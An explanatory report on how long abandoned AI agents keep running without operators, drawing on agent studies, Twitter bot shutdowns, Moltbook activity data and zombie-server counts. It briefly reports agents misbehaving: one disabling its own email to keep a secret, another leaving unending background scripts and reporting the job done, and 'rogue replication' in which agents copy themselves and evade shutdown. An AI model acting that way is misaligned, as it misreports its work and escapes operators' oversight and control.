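# Abandoned AI agents that keep running after their operators disappear

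## What an agent needs to keep running, and how it can lose its operator

An AI agent is software in which an AI model repeatedly chooses and carries out actions through tools, accounts or code, without a prompt for each step. Its operator is the person or organisation that set it running, pays for it or holds its keys, and could stop it. An abandoned agent can still run, but no operator is watching it, directing it or able to answer for it. The operator may have died, changed jobs, gone out of business, lost a password or stopped caring. There are few direct measurements of how long such agents last, so this section begins with the things an agent depends on and how each can fail.

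In a hypothetical case, a woman who sells bicycle parts online rents a small server for €15 a month and runs a customer-service agent on it. Every fifteen minutes a timer starts the program, which collects new email, sends the text to an AI model and acts on the output. It answers questions, follows up with couriers and issues refunds of up to €40 from the shop's payment account. Her debit card pays for the server and the model. She dies in March. Her family know about the shop but not the agent. When a customer emails at 9:12 the next morning, the agent replies in her name at 9:15.

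### What has to hold

For the replies to continue, the host (whoever supplies the machine, here a cloud company) must keep the server on, and the model provider (the company that runs the AI model) must keep answering the program's calls. The agent's credentials (the keys, tokens and passwords that let it use each service) must stay valid, as must the mailbox, shop and payment accounts behind them. Something must also wake the program, in this case a timer, and there must be money to pay the bills.

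Real agents are built in much the same way. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for two weeks while twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave. The agents used OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects an AI model to memory, tools and messaging services. Each had its own rented virtual machine with 20 gigabytes of storage, and they worked through chat and email accounts. They could start working without a human message in two ways. A "heartbeat" prompted them, every 30 minutes by default, to go through a checklist, and scheduled tasks ran at set times.

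*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's running cost into model calls, outside tools, cloud computing and storage, transaction fees, and the waste from failures and retries. Today a human operator normally covers all of these. Qu and colleagues call stopping such an agent trivial, since shutting down the process or revoking its credentials is enough. But this takes a person who knows that the agent exists and can get into the account, and in the bicycle shop case that person is dead.

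An agent also needs repairs, at least if it is to run for long. Shapira and colleagues report that their agents often got stuck during setup and that scheduled tasks frequently failed to fire, so a person had to restart a job or trigger a heartbeat by hand. One agent disabled its own email client while trying to keep a secret. In another test, about ten messages with attachments of about 10 megabytes each were enough to disable an email server. Some of these were early software problems, which an OpenClaw update partly fixed during the study. Better models may need less help, but someone would still have to empty a full mailbox.

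### Ways of losing an operator

In the podcast interview *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, uses an analogy from physics to explain what is new about these agents. Aristotle thought that a moving object needs a constant push, whereas Newton held that it keeps moving until something stops it. A service that stops unless someone pays every month is Aristotelian. Zittrain worries about the Newtonian agent, which stays on its path even though "whoever got it started might be long gone." Most real agents are a mixture, since they need a monthly payment but the payment is automated.

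This is why the operator's death doesn't immediately cut off anything the agent needs. The money stops later, when the bank learns of the death and blocks the card. The agent loses its machine and model after that, when the host and the model provider end service over the unpaid bills. Refunds may continue after the card is blocked, because they come out of the shop's own balance.

When an employee leaves a company, their agents keep their funding, machine and model, because the employer was paying for them. The agents are more likely to lose their credentials, and much depends on whether those were their own or the employee's. 1Kosmos, which sells identity software, describes agents that keep running because they log in with their own credentials, which nobody cancels when the employee's account closes. In JumpCloud's *Offboarding Humans, Leaving Zombies*, a manager's agents run on his personal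 credentials and still pull data after the IT department has revoked his direct access. Both examples are probably hypothetical, since both companies call the departing employee Sam. Whether closing a person's login also revokes the tokens issued under it varies from service to service, so Obsidian Security's general claim that an agent's credentials do not expire when its creator leaves is too strong.

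An agent loses the most resources when the company that operates it dissolves. The company's bank account closes, and that account pays for the server, the model access, the domain name and the mailbox. How fast this happens depends on whether anyone winds the company up properly or the founders just walk away.

An operator who loses their keys loses control of the agent, but the agent can keep running because it has its own working copy of the keys it uses. The clearest examples involve blockchains, which are shared ledgers maintained by thousands of independent computers. Whoever holds a secret key controls the funds, and no one can issue a replacement if it is lost. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design, describes hypothetical agents on such a ledger whose owners die, lose their keys, or belong to an online collective whose members lose interest.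 The ledger doesn't record any of these events, so a dead owner's wallet looks the same as one whose owner is temporarily inactive.

When an operator loses interest, the agent loses only its source of repairs. The payment card still works, the accounts are in order, and the operator could shut the agent down in a minute if something reminded them of it. This is probably the most common way for an agent to lose its operator.

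If one account from this month is accurate, an operator's silence led two agents to become more active rather than shut down. NDTV's *I Love You* (2026) relays a post by a pseudonymous user who had been ill and went to bed without telling the two OpenClaw agents on their laptop. Over the next six hours, the user says, each agent sent more than 60 messages, and the pair searched the laptop's files for an address and emergency contacts. The evidence is one person's story with screenshots.

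None of these routes requires an agent to resist anyone. Resistance is a separate problem, usually called *rogue replication*, a term that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies to agents that copy themselves, secure computing power and evade shutdown. The same work describes the result as a "shadow population" of instances that their organisation believes it has decommissioned and that no one oversees. Neglect can produce the same result, because an agent that would obey an order to stop may have nobody left to give it one.

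### Dormant, idling or active

Reports about forgotten agents tend to run together three conditions that differ in both danger and staying power.

A dormant agent is not acting, but its credentials still work and someone could start it again. Roval AI's *Agent decommissioning* describes a financial firm that retired an agent by switching off its trigger. Three months later, a security test found the agent's account still active, with write access to the customer database. The firm is unnamed, so the story is weak evidence, but the mechanism is real. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) separates revocation, which ends an agent's active session, from de-provisioning, which permanently removes its identity and entitlements. An agent that has only had its session revoked may keep its registration and its trust relationships with other systems, which an intruder could use.

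Other agents keep running without doing anything useful. In a study by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments in which model providers measure use. The bill for that few tokens is unlikely to draw attention on its own. When asked to monitor a file, one of the agents set up two background scripts with no end condition and reported that the job was done. Such scripts do not call the AI model, so they would keep running after the provider had cut the agent off, for as long as the server had power.

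Some agents' actions affect other people, like those of the agent that answers the dead shopkeeper's customers. 1Kosmos imagines a former employee's purchasing agent ordering 500 laptops for $340,000, which is discovered when the supplier calls to check. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) describes a scenario in which a shopping and media agent starts to malfunction, spamming forums and overloading services without its user's knowledge. This condition is the harmful one, but it is also the most likely to end, because the people affected complain.

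The difference between dormant and running agents matters for any count. Roval AI uses "ghost agents" for dormant identities with live privileges, while 1Kosmos uses the term for agents that are still working, so a survey that asks companies about ghost agents could be counting either. Dormancy should also be able to last longer than continued operation, because it needs only credentials and accounts that nobody has closed. It requires no timer, no model calls and hardly any money, so it can begin when activity stops and continue for years.

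### A simple model of lifetime

A stopping cause is anything that would end an abandoned agent's activity. Some stopping causes have dates. If the shop's domain name and email address lapse in ten months, the provider retires the AI model in fourteen, and the debit card expires in twenty, the agent will stop in ten months, at the earliest deadline. Adding five years to the card would not keep the agent running longer.

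Other causes can take effect in any month. Each has a hazard rate, which is the chance per month that it takes effect on an agent that is still running. Reliability engineers use the same approach for a machine that can fail in several ways. *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, in NIST's engineering handbook, gives the standard assumptions that the causes are independent and that the first to occur ends the system. If each rate is also constant over time, the chance of escaping a cause with rate λ for t months is e^(−λt). Because the causes are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is the product of these chances, so the exponents add. The system's failure rate is therefore the sum of the separate rates (SAS Institute, 2009), and its mean life is one divided by that sum.

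Suppose, using invented numbers, that the monthly hazard rate of an agent being stopped is 2% from an unpaid bill, 3% from a lapsed credential and 5% from a person noticing it. The total is 10%, so the agent's mean lifetime is 10 months. The median is about 7 months (0.693 divided by 0.10), because a few long-lived agents pull the mean up. About 30% of agents are still running after a year and 9% after two. Removing the risk of an unpaid bill would lengthen the mean lifetime only to 12.5 months, while removing the risk of someone noticing would double it to 20. If all three risks remain and the server's rent also runs out for good at twelve months, the mean falls from 10 months to 7.

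*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) uses a constant hazard rate to model whether agents finish long tasks, rather than how long they keep running, and recommends it as a baseline from which to measure deviations. Agents' lifetimes show large deviations from this baseline.

The causes of failure are correlated, so adding up their separate rates can underestimate how long an agent will run. Suppose the host, the model provider and the domain registrar each have a 5% monthly chance of going unpaid. If these failures are independent, the agent has about a 15% chance of stopping each month and lasts about 7 months on average. But if all three charge the same card, and only a problem with the card can stop payment, the monthly rate is 5% and the average is 20 months. Agents can also fail together, since the retirement of one model can stop thousands of them on the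 same day. An agent with a backup can survive the first failure. If it can switch between two model providers, each with an independent 5% monthly chance of dropping out, it loses the second after about 30 months on average, compared with 20 months for an agent with only one provider. Some stops are also reversible. Hu and Fangting's blockchain agents freeze when their wallets run out of funds and start again when anyone adds more, even decades later.

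The more serious problem is that agents differ. Suppose half of them have a hazard rate of 2% a month and half 18%. The average is still 10%, and the median life rises only from 7 months to just under 10, but the mean rises to nearly 28 months. After a year, most of the fragile agents have gone, 87% of the survivors are the durable kind, and the hazard rate among survivors has dropped to about 4%, although no individual agent's rate has changed. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of lifespans, gives the general result that if the death rate in early life falls with age in a suitably smooth way, the fall can always be interpreted as selection among individuals whose own rates are constant.

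This affects what an observer can infer from an agent's age. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* considers the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993. A rule that sets the hazard at one divided by present age gives it an even chance of lasting another 123 years. A constant hazard of one in sixty per year gives it about a 13% chance, because past survival does not change a constant rate. In a mixed population of agents, though, one that has already run unattended for three years is probably of the durable kind, so an average over all agents would badly understate how long it has left.

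### Three views

One view is that abandoned agents soon stop, because something they need fails within months and nobody is there to fix it. Another is that they keep running unnoticed, because payments renew automatically, credentials stay valid and nobody is responsible for checking. A third is that a self-funding agent, one that controls money and earns at least what it costs to run, could outlast everyone involved with it.

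In the lifetime model, people who hold the first view expect the hazard rates to add up to a large total for nearly every agent. Those who expect lingering think a sizeable group of agents is durable, while the concern about self-funding agents requires only a handful with rates close to zero. These groups disagree about several questions of fact. One is whether bills keep getting paid after the payer is gone, and whether money set aside in advance can cover them instead. Others are how long a model stays available and unchanged software keeps working, what happens to a failed company's servers and a dead person's accounts, whether anyone outside could tell that the operator is missing, and who takes over the addresses and keys left behind.

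## The case that abandoned agents soon stop: how large groups of bots died off

Automated accounts depend on people more than they appear to. They use companies' servers and websites, often for free, and those companies change their terms every few years. Each change requires the operator to do something, such as fill in a form or enter a card number. An abandoned account has nobody to respond, so the first change ends it, and an agent that relies on six services can be stopped by a change to any of them. People who expect abandoned agents to stop within months can therefore accept that bills renew automatically and credentials last for years, because their argument requires only that some service will soon need a response.

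Nobody seems to have argued at length that abandoned agents soon stop. The view is an inference from what happened to large groups of bots. Most of the evidence comes from two groups, the hobby bots that ran on Twitter until 2023 and the AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in January 2026.

### Twitter ends free access

Twitter had long let outside programs read and post tweets for free through its application programming interface, or API. On 2 February 2023, the company gave operators a week's notice that it would end free access, as Quartz's *Is it time to say goodbye to earthquake alerts and serendipitous art* reported. Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter the previous year, suggested charging about $100 a month and requiring an identity check, which he said would "clean things up greatly", according to Popular Science's *Twitter’s latest bad idea will kill vital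 research and fun bot accounts*.

A business can easily afford $100 a month, but most of these bots earned nothing. Andrei Taraschuk ran some 500 accounts that posted the work of dead artists to nearly 7 million followers. In an interview for Hyperallergic's *Is This the End of Twitter’s Beloved “Art Bots”?*, he said the project already lost money every month and guessed that the charge would cut out 99% of the developers who were just experimenting. According to *Another Castle Built On Shit*, a post on the blog kottke.org, the student behind @MakeItAQuote, which turned people's tweets into quotation images, said he would never have started it if there had been a fee.

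Operators began to announce closures at once. Cameron Ezell, whose bot posted a screenshot from the cartoon *King of the Hill* every 30 minutes, told its 78,000 followers that it would stop the following week but that a version would continue on Mastodon, a network of independently run servers. The Daily Dot also reported an announcement that @PossumEveryHour, which posted a possum photograph every hour to more than 579,000 followers, would stop on 9 February.

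Twitter then postponed the deadline, first to 13 February and later beyond it, according to Daily Pioneer's *Twitter launches new API with free, basic, enterprise tiers* (2023). Musk had meanwhile promised a free, write-only service for bots with good content, in reply to the owner of an account that had logged a cat's trips through a cat flap since 2011.

Liberate Science ran bots that announced new preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed) until 13 February, when they stopped posting. The organisation shut them down partly because of the cost, which *Shutting down our preprint bots* (2023) puts at about $600 a year for automation and $99 for a feed service. Users were also leaving Twitter, and volunteers had already built replacement bots on Mastodon.

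Twitter introduced the new prices at the end of March. *New Twitter API Tiers* (2023) reproduces the terms of the two cheaper tiers. The free tier let a program post 1,500 times a month but not read tweets. For $100 a month, a program could post 3,000 times per user and read 10,000 tweets. An enterprise tier cost $42,000 to $210,000 a month, according to Nieman Lab, a Harvard site that covers journalism.

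The free level allowed enough posts for an hourly bot, which posts 744 times in a 31-day month, and even for Ezell's half-hourly screenshots, at 1,488. The simplest bots could therefore keep posting for free, but only if somebody applied. Gizmodo reported that developers had 30 days to switch, and that those who wanted the free level had to explain to Twitter everything they planned to do with it. Twitter warned in a notice, copied on GitHub, that any developer account that had not moved would be affected by 29 April at the latest.

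That date passed as well, and many bots whose operators had done nothing kept posting. Creative Collaboration's *Twitter is suspending API access for popular bots like hourly animals* (2023) describes how Twitter cut them off in June. @PossumEveryHour lost its access on 23 June, 134 days after it had been expected to stop. Twitter posted a notice in the developer portal saying that the app had broken its rules, but a missing operator would never have read it.

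Each bot's fate then depended on its operator. Some operators could revive their bots by manually setting them up again on the new free tier, although the bots would post less often. That would not have helped @MakeItAQuote, which had to read tweets to detect mentions. The operator of @SbFramesInOrder, which posted *SpongeBob SquarePants* frame by frame, moved to the rival network Bluesky. The operator of a similar account for *Breaking Bad* decided to pay until it had posted every frame of the series. Few others would pay, and institutional backing didn't guarantee a bot's survival. Nieman Lab shut down Fuego, its bot for collecting links from journalists, when Twitter asked for more than $42,000, according to The Desk's *Nieman Journalism Lab shuts down Twitter bot ‘Fuego’* (2023).

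### How many bots went silent

Nobody appears to have counted the bots that closed, so the share that survived is unknown. In *RIP Twitter bots*, Mendoza (2023) estimated that thousands would shut down within a week, but the timing was wrong for at least some of the best-known ones.

Cheap Bots, Done Quick! would have been the natural place to count abandoned bots. It was a free website where people with little programming experience could build a Twitter bot, and Programming Historian's *An Introduction to Twitter Bots with Tracery* taught researchers to use it. Many bots on a site like this share one connection to Twitter, so one decision can stop them all from posting. But there seems to be no public figure for how many bots the site ran in 2023, or how many still had an owner who looked at them.

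The hobby bots were also a small part of Twitter's automated population. Alphr's *The art of the Twitter bot* mentions an earlier regulatory filing in which Twitter disclosed that 8.5% of its 307 million users, or about 26 million accounts, showed signs of being bots. API prices would not have affected many of them, because a program can also use the ordinary website as a person would. The technology entrepreneur Anil Dash predicted, in a post quoted by Quartz, that abusive bots would go around the API as they always had. If he was right, the pricing change removed the bots whose makers followed the rules and left the others running.

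### What the Twitter case supports

The June suspensions are good evidence that abandoned bots stop working when a change needs a human response. A bot whose owner had died in 2019 lost access in the same way as one whose owner was following the news, but only the living owner could register again.

These cases are poor evidence that abandoned bots stop soon. When the announcement came, the cat-flap account had run for nearly twelve years and Taraschuk's bots for about nine. Taraschuk suspected that Twitter wanted to get rid of "zombie applications" that kept running although nobody had maintained them in ages. If he was right, plenty of unattended software had survived for years on Twitter's free access. In the lifetime model, Twitter's decision was a stopping cause that applied to every bot on the same date, which nobody knew in advance. A bot abandoned in January 2023 lasted about five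 months, while one abandoned in 2015 could have lasted eight years.

The suspensions also hit accounts that nobody had abandoned. According to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s Twitter Tweaks Nuked These 13 Useful Emergency Service Bots*, more than half a dozen National Weather Service accounts announced that Twitter had barred them from the API. A count of silent bots, if one existed, would therefore include both abandoned bots and bots whose operators were still active.

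AI agents can also adapt in ways that most hobby bots could not, so some of the changes that stopped every unattended script in 2023 would probably not stop every unattended agent today. A hobby bot was usually a fixed script that could not fill in a registration form. An AI agent with a browser and a mailbox might read the notice, write the required explanation and register itself. This is less likely to work where the service wants a new payment card or proof of identity, and it cannot work if the agent's own model is no longer available, since the agent needs the model to think of a fix.

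### When the host closes

Bots can also stop when the services they run on or post to close or end their free plans. Heroku, a cloud host that many hobbyists used, ended its free plans in November 2022. The volunteer who ran botsin.space, a Mastodon server for bots, stopped it accepting new posts in December 2024, and Glitch stopped hosting projects in July 2025. Good figures on how many bots each change stopped are also missing.

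These closures stopped the bots' programs, whereas Twitter left the programs running but refused their posts. A host's closure is closer to what would happen to an agent on a rented server. In either case, the remedy was for an operator to copy the program elsewhere and start it again.

They also show how soon one deadline follows another. Liberate Science ran its feed service on Glitch, so even if somebody had kept its preprint bots alive through Twitter's change in 2023, the bots would have lost that service two years later. A bot that moved from Twitter to botsin.space would have had to move again within two years. An operator who cares can manage a move every couple of years, but an abandoned bot would survive each change only by luck.

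### Moltbook

Moltbook offers evidence about AI agents themselves. It is laid out like the discussion site Reddit, and its agents run on OpenClaw, the framework that Shapira and colleagues used. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent joins. The agent registers, a human confirms it by email and with a post on X (formerly Twitter), and the agent adds Moltbook to its heartbeat. At each beat, it fetches instructions from Moltbook's server and follows them, checking the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. After the first day, this takes no human effort. If agents kept going by default, Moltbook should have kept most of its agents.

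*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from the site's creation on 27 January to 6 October 2026. The number of agents active in a given week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and then fell more than tenfold. By October, fewer than 7% of the 184,909 agents that had ever posted or commented were active in any one week. The crawler caught only about 85% of new posts from June onward, but a gap of that size can't explain a tenfold fall.

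Zerhoudi and colleagues found much the same after only 40 days. Of 53,809 agents that had acted at least five times, 49,891 (92.7%) had gone silent by the end of their crawl on 9 March. The largest group was last seen around 1 and 2 February, within a week of the launch. They describe a "disposable-agent model" in which people activate agents in waves, and the agents produce a burst of output and then disappear. This is probably the closest anyone has come to stating the view that agents soon stop, although they were studying whether Moltbook works as a social network, not how long software lasts.

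Their definition of "stopped" is broad, however, and covers any agent that did nothing in the last two days of the crawl. An agent that acts at random about once every eight days would just reach the minimum of five actions in 40 days, but it would have a 78% chance of being inactive in any two-day window, and so of being counted as stopped while still running. The 92.7% figure is therefore an upper estimate. The true figure may not be far below it, since most agents on a 30-minute heartbeat presumably act more often than once every eight days.

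### A median life of two and a half minutes

*Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) followed 15,082 accounts over Moltbook's first twelve days. The median lifespan, measured from an account's first observed action to its last, was 2.48 minutes. After 72 hours, 13.1% of accounts were still active.

The median is so low because 46.3% of the accounts acted exactly once, which gives them a lifespan of zero. The median account sits just above this block. Leaving the one-time accounts out changes the picture a good deal:

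| Time since first action | Still active, all accounts (Price and colleagues) | Still active, accounts that acted at least twice (calculated from the same figures) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 40.8% | 76% |
| 24 hours | 23.6% | 44% |
| 72 hours | 13.1% | 24% |

An account that posts only once may belong to someone trying out the site, or to a script that registered accounts in bulk. Such an account is weak evidence of how long a working agent keeps running.

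Even the figures in the right-hand column are too low, because the study ended after twelve days. An account that first appeared on the last afternoon could not have a recorded lifespan of more than a few hours, however long it went on to run. Mean lifespan falls from 85 hours for the earliest arrivals to 0.7 hours for the latest, and much of that fall must come from the shorter time left to observe later arrivals. Survival studies normally treat the lifespan of accounts still active at the end as unknown, but Price and colleagues measured every lifespan up to the last action they saw.

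They also saw only part of the activity. Their 20,040 posts are about a tenth of the number that *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) counted for nearly the same days. Missing posts make measured lifespans shorter. Suppose an agent posts ten times over three days and a crawler has a one-in-ten chance of catching each post. If the crawler catches any of them, there is about a 60% chance that it catches only one and records a lifespan of zero. This example shows only the direction of the error, because the real crawler's gaps may not have been random and it also caught many comments.

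The dropout rate fell over time, which makes the full curve more informative than the median. In the first hour, 59% of accounts dropped out. The survivors then dropped out at about 2.4% an hour for the rest of the first day, and at about 1.2% an hour over the next two days. A mixture of fragile and durable agents would produce a falling rate like this, and the fall makes extrapolation unreliable. If the rate had stayed at 1.2% an hour, only about one account in 20,000 would have been active after a month, and Moltbook would have been empty by March.

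De Marzo and colleagues still counted roughly 10,000 new posts and several tens of thousands of comments a day in October, at the end of their study. Only a few tens of new agents were joining each day, or a few hundred a week, so newcomers can't account for much of this activity. Most of the agents still posting in October had been there for weeks or months, unless the number active each week had shrunk far below the 12,000 or so that a tenfold fall implies.

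### Silence on one site

An agent that goes quiet on Moltbook may still be working elsewhere. Chen and colleagues point out that these agents are mainly personal assistants and coding tools, and suggest that the agents went back to that work as the novelty of Moltbook wore off. An owner can end an agent's activity on Moltbook by deleting one line from its heartbeat checklist, and the agent will still answer the owner's email. None of the four studies observed the machines the agents ran on, so they can't show whether a quiet agent was still working elsewhere or had stopped running.

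Moltbook's own decisions also affected how active the agents appeared. Agents fetch their instructions from the site, so a change to one file can change the behaviour of all of them within the hour. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that daily posts halved after Moltbook rewrote the heartbeat instructions on 1 March. A drop like this can look like a die-off even if all the agents are still running. The site has also forced agents to authenticate again, which would silence any whose operator failed to respond.

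Many of these deaths may not be independent. Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million registered agents, but according to De Marzo and colleagues, the security company Wiz found about 17,000 people behind them, an average of 88 agents each. When one person loses interest and closes a script, dozens of accounts can fall silent at once. The survival curves count these as separate deaths, even though one person's decision caused them all. Some accounts were hardly agents at all. Chen and colleagues found that the site deleted 57,093 posts in February, and that 87% of them matched keywords for spam, most of it from schemes to create cryptocurrency tokens. Someone who sets up an account for such a scheme has no reason to keep it running after the scheme ends.

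The agents that stayed kept posting even though their posts drew far fewer comments. Chen and colleagues found that Moltbook still received between 3,600 and 4,400 posts on each full day in the week from 10 February. The average post drew 1.7 comments, down from 31.7 at the launch, and more than half drew none. Most people stop posting when nobody responds, but an agent following a checklist continues because nothing on the checklist depends on an audience. One of the persistent accounts that Zerhoudi and colleagues examined had acted 58,995 times, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions, so at least some of the remaining agents were probably running on a bare script.

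The largest difficulty for the view is that most of these agents had operators. When someone tires of an agent and switches it off, they add to the dropout figures, but an abandoned agent has no operator to switch it off. To estimate how long it would last, one would have to remove deliberate shutdowns from the dropout rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents on Moltbook drop out at 40% a month and that three-quarters of this is owners switching them off. Abandoned agents would then drop out at 10% a month and last ten months on average instead of two and a half. Nobody has measured how much of the dropout is deliberate, and if nearly all of it is, the Moltbook figures are almost no evidence of how long abandoned agents last.

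## The case that abandoned agents linger unnoticed: idle servers and forgotten workplace agents

People who expect abandoned agents to linger argue that organisations lose track of what they run and that nobody is paid to switch it off. An owner who tires of an agent on Moltbook can switch it off in a minute. This is harder in a company, where responsibility for an agent is divided. The employee who built it may have moved on, the IT department that could stop it may not know what it is for, and the bill goes to someone else.

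The argument is older than AI agents. Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher at Stanford University, made it in 2015 about servers that companies had left running for no purpose. "It's not a technical issue as much as a management issue," he said in CIO's *1 in 3 data center servers is a zombie*. According to Data Center Knowledge's *$30B Worth of Idle Servers Sit in Data Centers* (2015), he proposed giving each data centre "one boss, one team, and one budget".

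In *The Case of the Zombie Servers*, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, says these servers stay on because either no one knows they are unused or no one wants to risk switching them off. The second reason applies even when someone has noticed. A technician who unplugs an idle machine saves electricity that another department pays for, but gets the blame if the payroll system turns out to need that machine.

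### Counting comatose servers

*New data supports finding that 30 percent of servers are ‘Comatose’* (Koomey and Taylor, 2015) found that 30% of nearly 4,000 physical servers in North America were comatose, meaning they were powered on but had shown no activity for six months or more. TSO Logic, which sells software for finding waste in data centres, supplied the readings from its customers' servers.

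Some of these servers would never be used because companies had bought too many. Koomey and Taylor counted these surplus machines but left out those waiting to go into service. Aaron Rallo, TSO Logic's chief executive, told Data Center Knowledge that IT departments buy servers years ahead, based on forecasts that rarely come true. Surplus machines are no evidence of how long a program lasts after its operator leaves, and the 30% figure doesn't separate them from abandoned ones.

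The follow-up, *Zombie/Comatose Servers Redux* (Koomey and Taylor, 2017), covered more than 16,000 physical servers, about four times as many as the earlier study. It also covered 32,000 virtual machines, according to Koomey's *Our newest work on comatose/zombie servers, out this week*. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares a physical machine with others. Agents on rented servers usually run in one, so the virtual machine figures are the closer comparison.

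TSO Logic's software checked each machine every five minutes for network traffic, users, connections, and processor and memory use. Koomey and Taylor called a machine active if it showed activity in at least 5% of 15-minute intervals, idle if it showed activity less often, and comatose if it showed none.

| Machines | Year of data | Comatose |
|---|---|---|
| Physical servers in the original five facilities | 2014 | 30% |
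| Physical servers in four of those five | 2014 | 34% |
| Physical servers in the same four, a year later | 2015 | 8% |
| Physical servers in seven new facilities | 2015 | 23% |
| Virtual machines in the four old and seven new facilities | 2015 | about 30% |

For companies that had done nothing about the problem, Koomey and Taylor combined the first and fourth rows and arrived at 25%. They write that the six months contained 5,760 intervals of 15 minutes, but that many intervals make only 60 days. The number may be a harmless slip, but if the software really monitored the servers for only 60 days, some of the "comatose" ones may have had work to do once a quarter.

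The fall from 34% to 8% is the most useful result for judging how long forgotten things last. It happened within a year of TSO Logic showing the companies which of their servers were idle. This supports Koomey's claim that the obstacle was managerial, since the companies could switch off most of the machines once they had a list. Lingering can also end abruptly. In the lifetime model, the chance of anyone noticing is close to zero for years, and then companies remove three-quarters of the group after one inventory. Other companies might switch off fewer servers with the same list, because the companies in this study were already looking for waste. Some of the facilities also added new servers during the year, which lowers the comatose share even if no machines are switched off.

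About 30% of the virtual machines were comatose, even though the sample included the four facilities that had just cleared out their hardware. A company can count its physical servers by walking through a building, but it can find virtual machines only by searching its records, so clearing out the physical servers may leave comatose virtual machines in place.

Both studies measured how many servers were comatose at one time, not how long they stayed that way. If a company's total number of servers is stable, the comatose share equals the share that become comatose each year multiplied by the average number of years they stay on afterward. A 30% comatose share could therefore mean that 10% of servers become comatose each year and stay on for an average of three years, or that 30% do and stay on for an average of one. The studies can't distinguish between these cases, although the difference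 would matter a great deal for an abandoned agent.

### From five facilities to ten million servers

Newspapers and campaigners repeated the figure of 10 million comatose servers worldwide. Koomey and Taylor explain in a footnote that they took the research firm IDC's count of 35 million servers worldwide in 2012 and assumed that 30% were comatose, as in their sample. Anthesis, the consultancy where Taylor was a partner, then assumed in its press release *30% of Servers Are Sitting "Comatose"* (2015) that each server cost $3,000, and announced that $30 billion of capital was sitting idle.

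This calculation assumes, without testing it, that the rest of the world resembled TSO Logic's customers. The result also depends on which server count is used. IDC's figure for 2014, the year of the readings, was 41.4 million, which would have given more than 12 million comatose servers.

The sample was also effectively much smaller than 4,000 servers, because they came from only five facilities, and the servers in each facility were run by the same manager, with the same budget and habits. A random sample of 4,000 would have had a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points either way. One facility, with about 1,000 servers, withdrew before the second study, and the comatose share among the remaining machines was 34% instead of 30%. The facility that left must therefore have had a rate of roughly 18%, about half that of the others. With differences this large between facilities, five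 are too few to estimate a worldwide rate to within a few points.

In *Our latest research on comatose servers*, Koomey called the sample small, and the press release described the findings as preliminary. The estimate gained credibility because it matched earlier ones. The consultancy McKinsey had put the share at up to 30% in 2008, and the Uptime Institute, which advises data centres, reached 30% in 2012 from its own customers' data. Uptime's figure for 2014 was 20%, but it attributed the drop to differences in how it collected the data, as CIO reports. A range of 20% to 30% seems reasonable for ordinary corporate data centres of that period, but the worldwide total is an illustration.

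Participants in a contest that Uptime ran in 2012 found about 20,000 comatose servers, and switching them off saved about 5 megawatts, or 250 watts per server. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, each server had been using about $220 of electricity a year, before cooling. That is roughly what the bicycle shop's agent costs in server rent. A large organisation can evidently overlook a sum of this size, at least when it is part of the electricity bill for a whole building.

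### Agents whose builder has left

The same habits could carry over to AI agents, and there are reasons to expect them to be worse. *The Recurring Task Your Agent Scheduled With Nobody To Inherit* (tianpan.co, 2026), an engineer's blog post, describes someone asking an agent for a weekly report. People rarely think about when such a report should end, and if the agent asks, they will tell it to leave the report running. In the past, they had to learn the scheduling system to set up the task, so they knew where to cancel it. When an agent does the setup, the user never learns where the task is.

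When that person leaves, an agent with its own credentials can keep working, and Obsidian Security points out that its alerts then reach no one.

Even a careful colleague who finds the agent may hesitate to remove it. *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?*, a Help Net Security essay that promotes the compliance software company Sprinto, gives two reasons. The agent may share an access token with other automated jobs, so nobody can tell which permissions are safe to cancel. Other systems may also depend on its work. In the essay's example, an agent keeps a customer record up to date, and a renewal system reads that record every Monday. If someone deletes the agent, the company may not notice the problem until weeks later, when it sends a customer a quote based on old data. Whoever finds the agent faces the same problem as the technician with the idle server, and leaving it alone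 is the safer choice for them.

The best available counts of unused agents come from Arrakis Security, which examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks for its 2026 threat report. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180, according to Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*. Tal Baron, the company's chief executive, said, "When an agent stops being used, nobody removes anything ..."

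The dormant agents kept their credentials and connections. About a quarter of them could still be started from outside the company through an unsigned webhook, a web address that starts a program whenever it receives a request, without checking who sent it. Of all the agents examined, 19% used keys or tokens that never expired.

The 60-day figure overstates dormancy because some agents run only once a quarter. A healthy agent on that schedule would look dormant about a third of the time, when its last run was more than 60 days ago. It would never go 180 days without running, so the 180-day figure of 44% is safer.

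Both percentages also leave out agents that had already been switched off, since Arrakis looked only at enabled ones. Suppose a company builds 1,000 agents, retires 900 and forgets 76 of the remaining 100. Its dormancy rate would be 76%, although it had forgotten only 7.6% of the agents it built. A company that retired none of its agents and forgot 76% of them would have the same rate.

The two Arrakis figures give a rough idea of how long agents stay dormant, but only with an assumption about growth. Of the agents silent for at least 60 days, 58% had been silent for at least 180. If companies' agents fall silent at a steady pace and someone removes dormant ones at a constant rate, that ratio implies an average of about seven months before removal. But the use of agents has been growing fast, which raises the share of recently dormant ones. If the number falling silent doubles every five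 months, the same ratio would appear even if nobody ever removed a dormant agent.

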